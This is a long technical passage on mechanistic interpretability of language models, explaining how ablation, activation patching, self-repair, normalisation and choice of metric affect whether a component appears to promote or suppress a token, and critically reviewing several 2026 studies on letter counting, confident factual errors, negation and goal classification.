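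| Model | MLP layers | Components with a negative activation | Correct when the sign is ignored | Correct when the sign is included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Ungated | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| Oskin's own GPT-2-style model | Ungated | 4% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gated | 48% | 52% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gated | 47% | 57% | 97% |

In the gated models, lists that ignored the sign were right little more than half the time. Almost all of the errors came from components with negative activations, for which the lists were right only 4% of the time in Llama and 11% in Qwen. Oskin tested only two gated models, but the form of the activation causes the problem, so other models with the same design should have it too.

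The sign gives the direction of the logit change, but the weights still don't fully describe the neuron. Oskin estimates that the tokens a component helps to predict depend about equally on its weights and on when it fires. The component's output vector alone narrows the candidates to about a seventh of the vocabulary, or about 7,000 tokens in GPT-2.

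## How can one test whether a component promotes or suppresses a token?

A component's weights and its direct logit attribution (DLA) describe its direct effect on a token's logit. To find out how the prediction depends on the component, researchers replace its output, run the rest of the model and measure the change. The sign of the result can depend on the replacement they choose, which later components they allow to respond, and how they measure the effect.

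### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other text.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the margin of "Mary" over "John". Its average output would add 2, and its output on the text chosen for resampling would add 3.5. If nothing else in the model changes, the three ablations give different results:

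| Replacement | New contribution | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 |
| Mean | 2 | −1 |
| Resample | 3.5 | +0.5 |

The head promotes "Mary" compared with writing nothing, but suppresses it compared with what it writes on the other text. Anyone who claims that a component promotes a token should therefore specify the replacement output as well as the rival token.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation because zero has no special meaning as an output. However, mean ablation can't detect anything a component writes on every text. For example, it would hardly affect head L0H2 in GELU-4L, which writes much the same vector on every text.

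Resample ablation uses an output the model really produces, but results from a single replacement text are unreliable. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially from prompt to prompt.

The choice of removal method matters less when the contribution is large. Oskin removed the same top-ranked components in all three ways, and the share of predictions that changed varied by no more than seven percentage points.

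### Patching between two prompts

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the second text deliberately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* describes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save each component's output.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its saved output from the clean run.

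The component's clean output promotes "Paris" relative to its corrupted output if the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" is higher in the third run than in the second, and suppresses it if the margin is lower. Researchers often divide this change by the difference in margin between the first two runs to get a score. With margins of 4, −4 and −2 in the three runs, the patch restores 2 of the 8 points that the corruption removed, so the score is 0.25. A component that suppresses "Paris" has a negative score.

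The experiment also works in reverse, by inserting a corrupted output into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Paris", corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one does. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one damages the prediction, but restoring only one has no effect.

Patching tests only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping outputs between these prompts reveals components that respond to the politician's name, but not components that make every country more likely, because those write the same thing in both runs. Such a component can raise the logit of "Germany" and still have a patching effect of zero.

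The type of corruption can reverse the sign of a component's measured effect. Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Head 0.10 in GPT-2 small helps with the sentence about Mary and John by signalling that a name has appeared twice. *Towards Best Practices* measured a negative effect for this head when the corruption was noise, but not when it replaced one name with another. The noise largely removed the head's usual attention pattern, so the negative sign probably came from the corruption. The paper recommends swapping in similar words where possible, so that the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence.

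### The direct route and the total effect

Ablation and patching normally let every later component respond to the change, so they measure a total effect. Path patching restricts the change to one route through the model. The researcher can isolate the direct route to the output by replacing the component's output only in the final sum and holding every later component at its original output.

If the replacement is zero and the final scale $s$ also stays fixed, the logit changes by exactly the DLA value with its sign reversed, so the experiment only checks the arithmetic. It adds information when the scale can adjust or when the replacement comes from another text.

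The direct and indirect parts of the total effect can have opposite signs. Suppose a head directly lowers the margin of "Mary" by 1, but also causes a later head to attend to "Mary", which raises the margin by 4. Direct logit attribution (DLA) would list the head as a suppressor because its direct effect is −1, but its total effect is +3, so removing it would lower the margin by 3.

Some heads in GPT-2 small work mainly through later heads. Four of them steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. When *Towards Best Practices* restored these four heads' clean activations in a corrupted run, the correct name regained its full margin (a score of 1.04). The heads' direct contributions to the two names' logits would be a poor guide to their importance.

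Ordinary patching also can't distinguish between two arrangements that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads what A wrote and amplifies or cancels it. Patching A can produce the same total effect in both cases.

Cancellation of this kind seems to be common in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write in seven families of open models. In five families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tended to partly cancel what the layer just before it wrote, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. The average cosine between the two layers' writes was about −0.2, so if the writes are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

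The researchers also changed the strength of a layer's output and found that the next layer's correction grew roughly in proportion. Removing a layer therefore removes much of the correction too, so the total effect should be smaller than the layer's own output suggests. They measured whole vectors, so their results don't show how much of any particular token's logit the next layer cancels. The pattern is absent in GPT-2, the model used for much of the evidence on negative heads.

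### Self-repair

Removing an important component can do less damage than its direct contribution suggests, even though later components lose an input they rely on. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On prompts about simple facts, a layer's direct effect was larger than the total effect of removing it for most layers and prompts. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

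To find out why, the researchers removed one attention layer and recomputed the direct contribution of every later layer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the top token's logit. Several later MLP layers had been lowering that logit and now lowered it less. This compensation is called self-repair, and the researchers call the attention layer's response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts can't be the only cause of self-repair.

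Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated by −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

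In experiments that removed single attention heads from models of several families on ordinary text, other components often compensated for the loss of a head in a later layer, an effect called self-repair. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing a head that raised the correct token's logit raised that logit further. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect did not predict the effect of removal at all.

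When repair is incomplete, removing a component still changes the logit measurably. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the Hydra study's figure of about 70% repair. At that rate, removing a component that contributes 2 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6.

Despite its name, self-repair doesn't require a mechanism for detecting damage. Copy suppression produces it automatically, because a head that suppresses a predicted token has less to suppress when that prediction weakens. McDougall and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small by removing name movers and comparing each later component's contribution to the correct name's margin before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). Component *c* accounts for this share of the repair:

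$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

Suppose a negative head's contribution to the margin goes from −2.0 to −0.8 and another head's goes from 0.1 to 1.9. The changes are 1.2 and 1.8, so the negative head accounts for 40% of the repair, even though it still lowers the margin. In the actual experiment, heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%.

Much of the rest comes from backup heads. When the name movers copy "Mary", backup heads attend less to "Mary" and negative heads attend more to it. Without the name movers, the backup heads copy the name more and the negative heads suppress it less. Both changes raise the margin for "Mary", so removing a name mover makes that head look less important than it was.

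Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions to the predicted token in his own GPT-2-style model. The token's logit fell by only 42%, 50% and 47%, respectively, of the components' total attributed contribution. He explains the shortfall as self-repair by the remaining components, but he measured the raw logit, so part of it may come from the final normalisation.

### Why removing a component can raise every logit

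Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller scale, which enlarges all the logits. If $s$ is the scale before the removal and $s'$ the scale afterwards, Rushing and Nanda show that a token's logit $z$ changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{s}{s'}-1\right)z + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

when no other component responds. The first term is the growth of the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the component's contribution. The existing logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution, so even a small change in scale can outweigh the loss.

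Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" has 12. A head contributes 0.2 to "Mary" and nothing to "John", and removing it makes $s/s'$ equal to 1.02.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 15.00 | 15.10 | +0.10 |
| "John" | 12.00 | 12.24 | +0.24 |
| Margin | 3.00 | 2.86 | −0.14 |

The raw logit makes the head look like one that lowers "Mary", but the margin correctly shows that it promoted "Mary" over "John".

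Rushing and Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M. Among the 2% of tokens to which one head contributed most, the normalisation scale fell for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head, which had no attention or MLP layer after it, could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had contributed to it. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

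Oskin measured how often the choice between raw logit and margin changes the answer. In his main model, the two disagreed about the direction of the effect in 3% of cases at the median number of components removed, and in 17% at worst. In other models, the disagreement reached 45%. In GPT-2, the raw logit gave a negative ratio of actual to predicted damage, meaning that removing components credited with raising the logit had raised it. Normalisation alone can produce such a value, as the formula shows, although Oskin calls it impossible.

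He therefore uses the margin, reasoning that a shift shared by all logits cancels out. This is only approximately right, because normalisation multiplies the logits instead of adding a constant to them. In the example, it also enlarged the original margin of 3 by 2%, or 0.06. If the margin had been 12, the same 2% would have added 0.24, more than the 0.204 lost with the head's contribution, so the margin would have risen overall. Very confident predictions therefore need a second run with the scale held fixed.

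### Which measures detect suppression?

The same intervention can look different under different measures. After an ablation, each measure has its own weakness:

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | Whether the token's own score rose or fell | A change in scale moves it |
| Margin over a fixed rival | Whether the token gained on that rival | It rises if only the rival's score fell |
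| Log-probability | Whether the token gained on the vocabulary as a whole | It barely changes near certainty and doesn't show which tokens moved |
| Probability | The change in how often sampling would choose the token | It can't fall much if it starts near zero |
| KL divergence | How far the whole prediction moved | It includes changes in unrelated tokens |
| Rank | Whether the token overtook another | It misses any change that doesn't cross a threshold |

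Probability is the riskiest metric for finding suppressors. *Towards Best Practices* patched GPT-2 small's attention heads from clean sentences about two names into corrupted ones, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. It detected the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 with either the margin or KL divergence, but missed 11.10 with probability.

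Measuring the change in probability failed to detect head 11.10 because the correct name's probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The threshold was a fall of 0.027, and patching 11.10 produced a fall of 0.022. That fall is large in relative terms, since going from 0.030 to 0.008 lowers the log probability by 1.3. When the paper replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither negative head was detectable this way, although both could still be detected using the margin.

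The margin can rise even when the target's logit doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. When "John" is the repeated name, the component promotes "Mary" over "John" without raising the logit of "Mary".

KL divergence is never negative, so researchers must compare two divergences to get a signed score. *Towards Best Practices* measured the KL divergence of the corrupted and patched outputs from the clean one, and subtracted the second value from the first. A negative score means the patch moved the prediction further from the clean output, but it doesn't show which token the component suppressed.

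KL divergence is more useful than the margin for checking whether a group of components explains a behaviour. A group can exceed the full model's margin by leaving out the suppressors. For example, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found reaches 114% of the full model's average margin without its two negative heads, so the less complete explanation looks better. KL divergence increases with a departure in either direction, although Heimersheim and Nanda regard negative components as an unsolved problem for such tests.

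### Does attribution find the components that matter?

Attribution can suggest which components to test if it keeps the sign. Oskin removed the top components under three rankings and measured specificity, which is the fall in the target's logit divided by the average absolute change in the other logits. A high value means the removal lowered the target's logit much more than it changed the others on average.

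| Components ranked by | Top 4 removed | Top 16 removed | Top 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Activation size | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The signed ranking was the most specific each time. The absolute ranking mixes components that raise the target's logit with components that lower it, so the effects of removing them partly cancel. Ranking by activation size tends to pick components that disturb the whole distribution. These figures come from a single model and use raw logits, so changes in scale affect them too.

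Results are less favourable for reward models, which give a whole response a single score that developers use to train chatbots. Attribution works in much the same way in these models, but it uses the direction of the score instead of a token's unembedding direction. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) ranked the 64 attention and MLP layers of two such 8-billion-parameter models by both attribution and patching, using one pair of responses from each of three categories. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation.

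In one comparison, the last MLP layer had the largest attributed contribution, at 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP layer changed the score by 30.31, although its attributed contribution was small. Nadaf suggests that later parallel paths compensate for the late layers, but this can't explain the result for the last MLP layer, because no component runs after it. That layer may have contributed about the same amount to both responses, in which case swapping its output would change little.

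The study gives good reason not to treat attribution as a measure of total importance. But it used only one pair per category and ranked components by the absolute size of their effects, so it doesn't show how often attribution gets the direction wrong. Patching an early layer at every position also changes the input to all later layers, so a large total effect there is unsurprising.

### A test procedure

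The following procedure combines these methods for a single component.

1. **Fix the position, the token and the rivals.** Choose the position that predicts the next token, the target token, and one or two named rivals. Keep the same rivals throughout, even if another token overtakes them after an ablation.
2. **Record the final rank and margin.** Also record the target's logit, each rival's logit, the target's log-probability and the final scale.
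3. **Compute signed attribution.** Calculate the component's contribution to the target, to each rival and to the average token. This shows whether a positive contribution to the margin comes from raising the target or lowering the rival.
4. **Ablate the direct path.** Hold all later components at their original outputs. Run this once with the scale fixed and once with it free, using the same replacement, to see how much of the change comes from normalisation.
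5. **Ablate with recomputation.** Use the same replacement and let all later components respond. The difference from step 4, with the scale free in both, is the indirect effect. Then try a second kind of replacement to see whether the sign depends on it.
6. **Compare with random components.** Remove the same number of components from similar layers, chosen at random. In Oskin's main model, random removals changed at most 5% of predictions, while removing the 128 top-ranked components changed nearly all of them. Most components write little, though, so a stricter control uses components whose outputs are about as large as the one under test.
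7. **Repeat on prompts with other right answers.** Include prompts on which the target is wrong and one of its rivals is right, to expose a fixed preference like that of head L0H2. Report the spread of the results as well as the average, because opposite effects can cancel.

Steps 3 to 5 can give several combinations of results. In the table, every entry refers to the target's margin over the same rival.

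| Attribution | Direct path removed | Removed with recomputation | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Margin falls | Margin falls | The component promotes the token both directly and overall |
| Positive | Margin falls | Little change | It promotes the token directly, but later components offset its removal |
| Positive | Margin falls | Margin rises | It promotes the token directly but suppresses it overall |
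| Negative | Margin rises | Margin rises | It suppresses the token both directly and overall |
| Negative | Margin rises | Margin falls | It suppresses the token directly but promotes it overall |
| Near zero | Little change | Margin falls | It promotes the token through later components |
| Near zero | Little change | Margin rises | It suppresses the token through later components |
| Positive | Margin rises | Any result | The scale or the replacement has reversed the sign, so repeat with the scale fixed and a zero replacement |

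The second row is easy to misread as evidence that the component doesn't matter. Comparing the later components' contributions before and after the removal distinguishes self-repair from cancellation that was already happening. If a backup head becomes more active, it has replaced the missing contribution. If a later head stops writing the opposite vector, it had been cancelling the component in the original run.

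These conclusions apply only to the prompts, rival tokens and replacements used in the test. If random components of similar size produce the same change, the result isn't specific to the component being tested.

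## When the right answer loses, was it pushed down or overtaken?

When a model gives a wrong answer, the right answer may have lost in one of three ways. Some component may have lowered its logit, another answer's logit may have risen by more, or the right answer's logit may never have been high enough to compete. All three can produce the same final ranking, and even the same margin between the two answers.

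Two papers from 2026 conclude that models suppress the right answer. Three others from that year found that models mainly promote either the eventual winner or a rival. The papers differ greatly in how well their measurements distinguish a logit that was lowered from one that was overtaken.

### A widening gap in letter counting

Language models are often bad at counting letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave twelve open models of up to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and many models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to nearly every prompt, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers almost evenly over the three digits.

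Simple linear classifiers could read the count from the residual stream at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model went on to answer wrongly. At the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, the classifiers' accuracy stayed below 80%. The researchers conclude that the model works out the right answer and that late layers then suppress it.

The classifiers can't establish that on their own, because a classifier can use any direction in the residual stream, including ones at right angles to the unembedding direction of "2". Its success shows that the model encodes the count, but the logit of "2" may never have been high.

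The evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens. On about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, Datta and colleagues tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{observed}) - P(\text{correct})$$

through the layers, where the observed token is the one the model finally outputs. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last attention layer by 9 and the last MLP layer by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the late growth came from the last MLP layer, which added about 7.5 points.

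The paper calls the gap a proxy for suppression because it captures both a rise in the wrong answer's probability and a fall in the right one's. For the same reason, it can't tell them apart. Suppose that "1", "2" and "3" have equal logits before the last layer and share all the probability, and that the right answer is "2". Three quite different updates then widen the gap by the same amount:

| Last layer adds to "1", "2" and "3" | P("1") | P("2") | Gap |
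|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, 0 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 36.4 points |
| 0, −1.61, 0 | 45.5% | 9.1% | 36.4 points |
| +1.86, +1, 0 | 63.3% | 26.8% | 36.5 points |

Only the update that subtracts 1.61 lowers the logit of "2". The update that adds 1 raises it, but the logit of "1" rises more and overtakes it.

The choice of prompts also favours a widening gap. On every prompt the model got wrong, the observed token finishes with a higher probability than the right one. If both probabilities are close to zero in the early layers, as they often are under the logit lens, the gap must grow at some later layer. Growth in the last layers shows when the wrong answer became more probable than the right one. A layer can also widen the gap without favouring either answer, if it sharpens the whole distribution when "1" already has the higher probability.

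Another number in the paper suggests that the right answer was overtaken. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer raised the probability of the default answer, "1", by about 30%. If this means percentage points and covers the same prompts as the gap, the right answer also gained about 13 points on average, because the last layer widened the gap by only 9 + 8 = 17 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, where the default answers rose by 7%, the same subtraction gives a fall of less than one point for the right answer. If the percentages are relative increases, neither conclusion follows.

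Datta and colleagues also used activation patching. They changed the word, the letter or both, patched components from the original prompt into the altered one, and measured the margin of the right count over the average of its two strongest rivals. Patching one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B reduced this margin by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs. This is better evidence than the gap because it comes from an intervention and uses logits. It shows that the head's output on the original prompt is worse for the right count than its output on the altered prompt.

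Several things limit what follows from it:

- The margin falls whether the head lowers the right count or raises its rivals.
- For patching, the researchers kept only pairs in which the model preferred the right count on the original prompt. The gap comes from prompts it got wrong, so the head may not have caused those errors.
- They weighted each score by its own size when averaging, so a few strong effects can dominate. If nine scores are +0.03 and one is −0.30, the plain average is −0.003, but the weighted one is −0.14.
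- The paper places the head in the final layer and links it to the 9 points that the last attention layer added. But it labels the head L32, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers.

The same patterns appeared in larger and instruction-tuned versions of the models, so they are probably not specific to one checkpoint. It is still unclear what late layers do to the right answer. A more direct test would compute the last layer's contributions to the logits of "1" and the right digit separately, on the prompts the model gets wrong.

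### A low rank in confident errors

A low final rank is even weaker evidence that something pushed a token down. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it as such evidence in a study of confident factual errors. The study put 22,267 questions to five pairs of open models, each pair made up of a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while the instruction-tuned models gave between 560 and 2,061.

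The paper reports how the right answer's first token ranked in Mistral-7B. The token ranked first in 94.4% of cases when the model was confident and right, but in only 3.8% when it was confident and wrong. In more than 35% of the confident wrong cases, the token ranked below 50th. The paper concludes that the model suppresses correct tokens to low ranks in the vocabulary.

The 3.8% results almost entirely from how the cases were chosen. When the model's answer is wrong, the right answer's first token can rank first only in special cases, such as when both answers begin with the same token. The base version of Mistral-7B had a similar figure, 4.1%, so these figures don't suggest that the extra training pushed right answers further down.

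How far down the right token ranks is more informative, and it depends mainly on how well known the answer is. PopQA contains many questions about obscure people and things, while TriviaQA leans towards better-known facts. These are the positions of the right token when the model was confident and wrong:

| Model and questions | Ranked second | Median rank | Below rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 8% | 42 | 35% |
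| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 17% | 6 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 11% | 16 | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 20% | 5 | 6% |

One would expect this if the models haven't learned many of the obscure answers. If nothing in the model raises the right token, it stays among thousands of other unlikely tokens and no component has to lower it. The paper attributes the low ranks on PopQA partly to missing knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the word "suppressed".

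In Mistral-7B, the logit lens margin between the top two tokens stayed below about 0.3 through the first 26 of 32 layers, then rose above 4 within about three layers. The eventual answer settled into first place at layer 28.4 on average when the model was confidently wrong, and at layer 27.3 when it was confidently right.

But this margin compares the winner with the runner-up, and the right token was the runner-up in at most a fifth of the errors. In the other cases, the margin mostly shows one wrong token's growing lead over another. The margin also grew the same way when the model was right. Its late growth therefore seems to be how these models become confident about any answer, and provides no specific evidence about tokens that lose.

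In Mistral-7B, the top token's logit was on average 9.79 higher than the right token's, which makes the top token about 18,000 times as likely. That gap is far too large for a near miss, but it could exist because the right token's logit fell, because the top token's rose, or because the right token's was always low.

*The Alignment Paradox* also trained classifiers on the intermediate layers to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. They did this moderately well, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper cites the classifiers as evidence that the model doesn't retain the right token internally. But a classifier can detect that an answer is probably wrong without any trace of the right one, so this result doesn't settle whether the right token was ever present.

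The questions that only the base model gets right would be better to examine. There must be many, since Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 41.6% with instruction tuning. The base model puts the right token first on these questions, so missing knowledge is less likely to explain the tuned model's errors. Comparing that token's logit with the average logit in both models would show whether it fell or another answer rose past it.

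### Late attention and the word "not"

Models also make many mistakes when a prompt contains "not". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation. "An animal that is an amphibian is a" should continue with a word like "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with a word like "mammal". For each pair, they compared the logits of two fixed answers, one correct for each prompt.

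Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct answer has the higher logit. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which adding the negation moves the margin towards the answer that is correct for the negated prompt. Suppose the logit for "mammal" is 6 below the logit for "frog" on the positive prompt and 1 below it on the negated one. Adding "not" moved the margin by 5 towards "mammal", so the pair counts towards sensitivity, but "frog" still has the higher logit, so the model gets the negated prompt wrong.

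The last column shows accuracy on the negated prompts after the researchers disabled attention in the later layers.

| Model | Accuracy, positive | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Negated, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
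| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models nearly always respond to "not" in the right direction, but often not by enough. Their high sensitivity is evidence against guessing, even when accuracy is near 50%. The training history of OLMo 2 is too, because its accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training and then partly recovered, while a model that was only guessing would have stayed near 50%.

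The researchers disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards by allowing the last position to attend only to itself and to the first token of the text. This stops the late heads from bringing in anything else from the prompt, but it is a fairly mild change because those two positions already receive 64 to 80% of the attention in these models. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, by 8 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy on positive prompts was almost normal by the layer where the cut worked best. The gains are somewhat optimistic estimates because they come from the best layer for each model.

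Zhou and colleagues conclude that late attention heads respond to the association between "amphibian" and "frog" regardless of the "not". In Llama 3.1, disabling a window of layers around layer 17 improved accuracy on negated prompts. Disabling a window around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy, so the model seems to do much of its useful processing of negation there.

This is causal evidence that late attention moves the margin towards the wrong answer. The paper describes the shortcut as raising "frog", but the evidence is equally compatible with it lowering "mammal", because the accuracy score uses only the sign of the difference between them. The paper's description is plausible because "frog" is closely associated with a word in the prompt, and there is no obvious reason for the heads to affect "mammal". Reporting the change in each answer's logit, relative to the average token, would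 distinguish between the two explanations.

The paper does examine promotion and suppression separately in its study of how the model processes "not" correctly. Given "not an amphibian", the model could lower the logits of tokens for amphibians, or build a representation of the whole phrase and raise the logits of tokens that fit it. The researchers unembedded the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 and listed the ten tokens with the highest logits and the ten with the lowest. Another language model then judged whether any of the highest were related to the negated phrase ("not gas") and whether any of the lowest were related to the concept ("gas").

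In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer raised a token that fitted the negated phrase. For "not gas", attention raised "solid". In more than 30%, at least one layer lowered a token related to the negated concept, such as "Europeans" when the prompt excluded Europe. Both patterns were most common at layer 14, so the same layer seems to raise suitable answers and lower unsuitable ones.

The difference between 80% and 30% probably overstates how much more the model relies on promotion. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so the judge had a better chance of finding a match among the raised tokens. Counting examples also ignores effect size. One layer that lowers the logit of "frog" by 3 could matter more than several that each raise "mammal" slightly. Still, the results show that promotion is common here and suppression also occurs.

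Later MLP layers seem to add to the promotion. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's output into parts that may be easier to interpret. On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one part at layer 21 raised the logits of "Windows" and ".exe". The tokens that these parts lowered were mostly uninterpretable. This evidence is thin, because they examined about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable parts of this kind for only 8.

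### Scoring the two answers separately

A margin can't show which of the two answers moved, so it is better to score each answer separately. An appendix to *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) does this. The main paper studies how Qwen3-4B weighs near-term gains against long-term ones. In the appendix, the model has the simpler task of classifying a goal as "short" or "long".

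The researchers built 160 pairs of prompts with opposite answers. They inserted activations from a run on one prompt (the clean run) into a run on the other, and measured how this changed the log-probabilities of both answers. Here the clean run's answer is the right one, so the wrong answer should lose. The question is whether the model pushes the wrong answer down or the right answer overtakes it.

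Patching the residual stream at successive layers eventually made the right answer likely and the wrong one very unlikely. The right answer reached half of its full change in log-probability at layer 22. The wrong answer reached half of its change at layer 25 when it was "long" and layer 27 when it was "short". It looked like the model first promoted the right answer, then suppressed the wrong one in a separate stage.

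The researchers then patched attention and MLP layers one at a time. Attention in layers 21, 24, 26 and 30 had the largest effects. In seven of the eight combinations of these layers with the two possible answers, the right answer's log-probability changed at least four times as much as the wrong answer's. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore suspected that late MLP layers caused the suppression, but the test didn't support this. In layers 28 to 35, the MLP effects on the wrong answer were small and mixed in sign. When the right answer was "long", the MLP outputs of layers 27 and 28 made the wrong answer slightly more likely.

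They conclude that both attention and MLP layers mostly promote the right answer, and that the wrong answer falls through many small contributions. The conclusion about late MLP layers is more secure than the one about promotion, because these scores are log-probabilities, not logits.

If two answers hold nearly all the probability, their log-probabilities depend only on the margin between them. Raising the right answer's logit by 2 and lowering the wrong answer's logit by 2 have exactly the same effect on both. Suppose the right answer starts 5 logits behind and ends 5 ahead, and the margin rises steadily from one to the other. The two log-probabilities then change at very different times:

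| Share of the margin restored | Right answer's log-probability | Wrong answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49% of its full change | 1% |
| 50% | 86% | 14% |
| 75% | 99% | 51% |

The right answer seems to rise before the wrong one falls, although a single steady process produces both changes. The measurements in the appendix show the same order. The margin was 75% restored at layer 27 for both answers, close to where the wrong answer had fallen halfway.

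The same arithmetic affects the patches to single layers. Each patch starts from a run in which the wrong answer leads, where a moderate change in the margin moves the right answer's log-probability much more than the wrong answer's. One would therefore expect a ratio of four to one even from a layer that only lowers the wrong answer's logit. This inference from the softmax formula assumes that "short" and "long" hold most of the probability, which is likely for a two-way classification. The exact figures depend on the margins in each run.

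The appendix also reports the margin itself, which avoids this problem and supports part of the appendix's conclusion. A layer that strongly suppressed the wrong answer would restore much of the right answer's margin when patched in. No MLP layer restored more than 13% at the final position, while the strongest attention layer restored about 31%. A single late MLP layer therefore can't explain the wrong answer's fall, although many layers could each lower its logit a little.

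The last MLP layer is odd because inserting its output from the clean run favoured the wrong answer. The patch made "short" less likely when the right answer was "short" and more likely when it was "long". This is the study's closest example of a late component working against the right answer, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues can't rule out that the effect comes from the final normalisation.

### Losing tokens with a positive total

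Direct logit attribution avoids the softmax problem because it works on logits. Oskin used it to ask whether models contain groups of components that mean "not this token". He looked for pairs of positions in ordinary text where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. The model might predict "Paris" at one position and "London" at the other. Each token is then a plausible alternative at the position where the model predicts the other, and the difference in predictions must come from what attention brought in from earlier in the text.

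He collected 100 such pairs per model. For each token, he added up the contributions of all attention and MLP components, measured relative to the average token. This gave the following picture of the losing token:

- Its total contribution was still positive in at least 95% of pairs.
- It kept 58 to 73% of the total it had at the position where it won.
- The winner beat it by a median of three to five logits.
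- The contributions against it were no larger than those against any other token.

"London" might have a total of 12 where it wins and 8 where it loses to "Paris", which has 12. The model raises "London" less in the second case, but still well above the average token, so Oskin concludes that losing tokens are overtaken.

The positive total is the weakest evidence here, because the average covers the whole vocabulary and nearly any token that fits the last four words will be above it. In the sentence about Mary and John, "Mary" has a positive total even though two late heads lower its logit. A positive total shows that the components together raise a token's logit above the average, but some of them may still have lowered it enough that the token lost first place.

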